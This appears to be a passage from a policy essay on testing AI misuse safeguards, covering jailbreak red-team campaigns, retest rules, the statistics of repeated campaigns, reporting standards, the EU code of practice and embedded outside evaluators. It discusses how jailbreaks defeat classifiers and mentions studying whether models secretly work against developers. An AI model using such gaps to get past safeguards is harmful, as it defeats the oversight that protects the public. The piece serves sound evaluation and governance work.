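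The developer might have worked faster on a serious jailbreak, but then it should have put a separate limit for narrow jailbreaks in the protocol and tested its emergency procedure in a drill. To pass, it now has to show faster responses in new drills. If the fix meant retraining the classifier, it also needs a new campaign, because the 2,720 hours of testing were on the old classifier. In the meantime it could offer Y to vetted customers under a separate claim.

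Testing the rule on invented results like these before a campaign takes little effort and can reveal gaps. NTI's working group plans a similar exercise, in which evaluators apply the same finding to decisions about safeguards, deployment and release. The group wants to learn whether evaluators disagree because they read the evidence differently, assume different threats or set different thresholds.

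### Keeping the rule fixed

The developer can deposit a dated copy of the rule with the outside evaluator to prove that it set the rule in advance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), an existing reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, gives full credit only if the developer states which scores would show that a capability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before or after the test. The standard also calls for naming the findings that would prove the developer's overall conclusion wrong.

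Some changes to the protocol are unavoidable, for example when an expert finds a mistake in the grading rubric. Before anyone has seen a result, the developer and the evaluator can agree on any change and record the reason. After that, only the evaluator should be able to correct errors, and it should publish the verdict under both the old and the new wording. If the verdicts differ, readers can judge whether the correction was honest.

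The evaluator needs to have no part in designing the safeguards and no stake in the company's sales. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then assesses them. She also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Both problems are real, although Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and so has an interest in strict entry requirements for assessors.

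### After a fail

Developers test, fix and test again before they decide on a release, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If a model's risks aren't acceptable, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires the companies that sign it to add safeguards and then redo the whole risk assessment before going ahead.

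To retest a repaired safeguard, the developer can rehire the same red team or hire a new one. The old team knows the safeguards and can quickly tell whether a repair is superficial. But if it finds nothing the second time, it may just have run out of ideas. A sensible order is to give the person who found the jailbreak 40 hours to defeat the repair, then have a new team run the full campaign on a new frozen version. The new team needs unused requests, since the developer now knows which ones the first team got the model to answer.

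Repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose Y's real rate of jailbreaks is exactly at the limit and each repair closes only the jailbreaks the testers found. Y would pass a single campaign 5% of the time, but it would have a 23% chance of passing at least one of five campaigns, even though the product is no better. A developer that published only the last campaign would appear to have strong evidence.

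To prevent this, the developer can add the campaigns' results together unless it has rebuilt the safeguards. If the first campaign produces four universal jailbreaks and the second produces one, the second passes when judged alone. Together they produce five jailbreaks in 5,440 hours, which leaves a possible exposure of 5.5%, and Y fails. Before the second campaign begins, the outside evaluator should decide whether a repair is extensive enough for a fresh count.

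Commissioning several teams and publishing the most favorable result has the same effect. McCaslin and colleagues describe a similar practice in capability benchmarking, where companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model and tuned them to the benchmark. The evaluator should therefore keep a register of every campaign on a product, including those the developer stopped early.

### When to test again

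A pass covers one version of a product for a limited time. These events should lead to new tests:

| Event | Why the old result may no longer apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | It may give attackers more help and react differently to the same attacks | The full campaign |
| A routine classifier update | It may reopen an old jailbreak | Known attacks and harmless look-alikes, before the update goes live |
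| A retrained or loosened classifier | The red team spent its hours on a different product | The full campaign |
| A new access tier or reseller | Other attackers may get in, and other people run the identity checks | A campaign on that configuration and a test of the vetting |
| A public jailbreak, for this model or a similar one | Anyone can copy it | A replay the same day, then variants, then a campaign if it works |
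| Three months without any of these | Attackers have learned and have better tools | The full campaign |

A developer that updates its classifiers daily can't run a full campaign each time, but small changes add up. If each update lets through another 0.1% of known attacks, the daily change is too small to notice, but the total after 60 days is 6%. The developer should therefore compare each update with the version that passed the last full campaign. A large change in how often the classifiers block requests is also a reason to test again. Claude Fable 5.2's 55% drop in blocked requests would have been reason to do so even if the underlying model had stayed the same.

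The Commission's code contains a similar list. Companies must update the safety report they give the EU's AI Office if they have reason to believe their case for acceptable risk no longer holds. Such reasons include further training, new tools, a serious incident with a similar model, and new findings that cast doubt on earlier tests. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version.

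The code also requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have stayed the same. This exception suits safeguards poorly, because attackers can improve while the model stays the same. The company would then have to recognise the better attacks as one of the other reasons for an update. Some auditors plan shorter intervals. Desai describes a joint offering, with retesting every quarter, from the AICPA, an American accountants' body, and the company AIUC. It combines an established examination of a company's controls with AIUC's certification for AI agents.

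### What to report

STREAM has 28 criteria, which McCaslin and colleagues refined with feedback from 23 outside experts. A reader awards one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. The score reflects only how well the developer reports its tests, so a poor test can get full marks if the report makes its flaws visible. McCaslin and colleagues wrote this version for benchmarks of chemical and biological capability and say that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming. Much of it would still be useful in a version for safeguards.

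| Subject | In STREAM | What a safeguards version would add |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The attacker, the kind of misuse and the capability of concern | The deployment, and the other tools the attacker has |
| Version | The exact model and the safeguards active during the test | Classifier versions, account type and every change during the campaign |
| Effort | How testers drew out the model's abilities | Access, people, skills, hours per person, queries, tools and pay |
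| Grading | Who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed | The share of real jailbreaks that graders missed, and the tries allowed per request |
| Result | Typical scores, uncertainty and number of runs | Distinct jailbreaks, how much each unlocked, and the hours of testers who found nothing |
| Comparison | Human performance on the same test | The unsafeguarded model's answers |
| Response | Nothing | Time to detection and to a fix, including the slowest case |
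| Decision | What would overturn the conclusion, time allowed for interpreting results, and notable disagreements | All earlier campaigns on the same product, including fails |

On this list, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 would earn a full point for its detailed account of the UK AI Security Institute's access, but at most half a point for its vague account of the Institute's effort. The success rule for the four private companies, "multiple examples", could mean two or 20. But OpenAI did report that the Institute broke the safeguards in every round, which a company that only wanted to look good would have left out.

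Publishing the missing figures would hardly help an attacker. A developer can safely publish the protocol, hours, number of finds, scores and repair times. It should withhold the prompts, the working methods, the wording of the requests and the classifiers' exact thresholds. NTI's working group similarly forbids participants to share exact prompts, ways around safeguards, or weaknesses of particular models.

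It is harder to decide whether to publish results by stage. They show whether a jailbreak would be useful, but they could also help an attacker find the stage that the safeguards protect least. The developer could publish the number of stages that each jailbreak unlocked and name the stages only to the evaluator.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer share sensitive details with an independent party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. The statement should specify what the party did, because replaying all the jailbreaks and regrading a sample of the answers provides much stronger evidence than reading the developer's summary.

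### What outside rules require

The European Commission's code has the most detailed requirements. The Commission says the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. These providers can follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission was due to start enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

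Companies that sign the code have to test their safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaks. The more a company's case for release depends on its safeguards, the more thorough the testing must be. The testers must be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the attackers in the company's scenarios. Where appropriate, the testers also get access to the model's internal signals and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

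The code gives 20 business days, including test design and analysis of the results, as an example of enough time for most risks and test methods. Even if eight experts spent all of it attacking Y, they would work 1,280 hours. If they found nothing, the possible exposure would still be 6.6%, so the code's example would be too short for the invented protocol.

A company must involve independent outside evaluators unless its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or it searched early and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody, it must account for the extra uncertainty. After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the least protected version, and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. The AI Office receives the full safety report, with at least five randomly chosen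 samples from each relevant test, and the public gets a summary where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

Under the code, each company defines its own risk levels and adds a safety margin, partly in case someone gets around the safeguards. The code doesn't set a pass mark, so two companies could both comply and reach different verdicts on the same campaign.

#### The White House accord

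American companies have made looser commitments. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Desai adds that it doesn't define who counts as independent. An evaluator with only one week and an ordinary account could satisfy the accord.

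The US government also offers to review advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, it has not published the framework for these voluntary reviews. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. That would suit a safeguard test, because the reviewers would see something close to the final product. But outsiders can't check which models the framework covers or what thresholds it uses.

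#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The terms they have since agreed vary a good deal.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the clearest. METR has six researchers at Anthropic with company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and one of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

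| Evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Anthropic can't block publication and can request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | The evaluators can publish without approval |
| SecureBio and others in Anthropic's lowest tier | Narrow reviews | Anthropic has to give permission |
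| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can request removal of confidential details, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

These arrangements only partly cover misuse safeguards. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, is in the Anthropic tier with the least freedom to publish.

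Evaluators' right to publish was in dispute until recently. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports. The companies reasonably worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, but the same details can be essential for judging a model's risk.

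Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are another problem. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, a business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

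A red-team contract can settle most of this before testing starts. It can let the team publish the verdict, the hours spent and the number of finds without the developer's approval, and limit what the developer can remove to working attack details and a short list of trade secrets. The team should also be free to report how much the developer removed and whether the removals affect the verdict.
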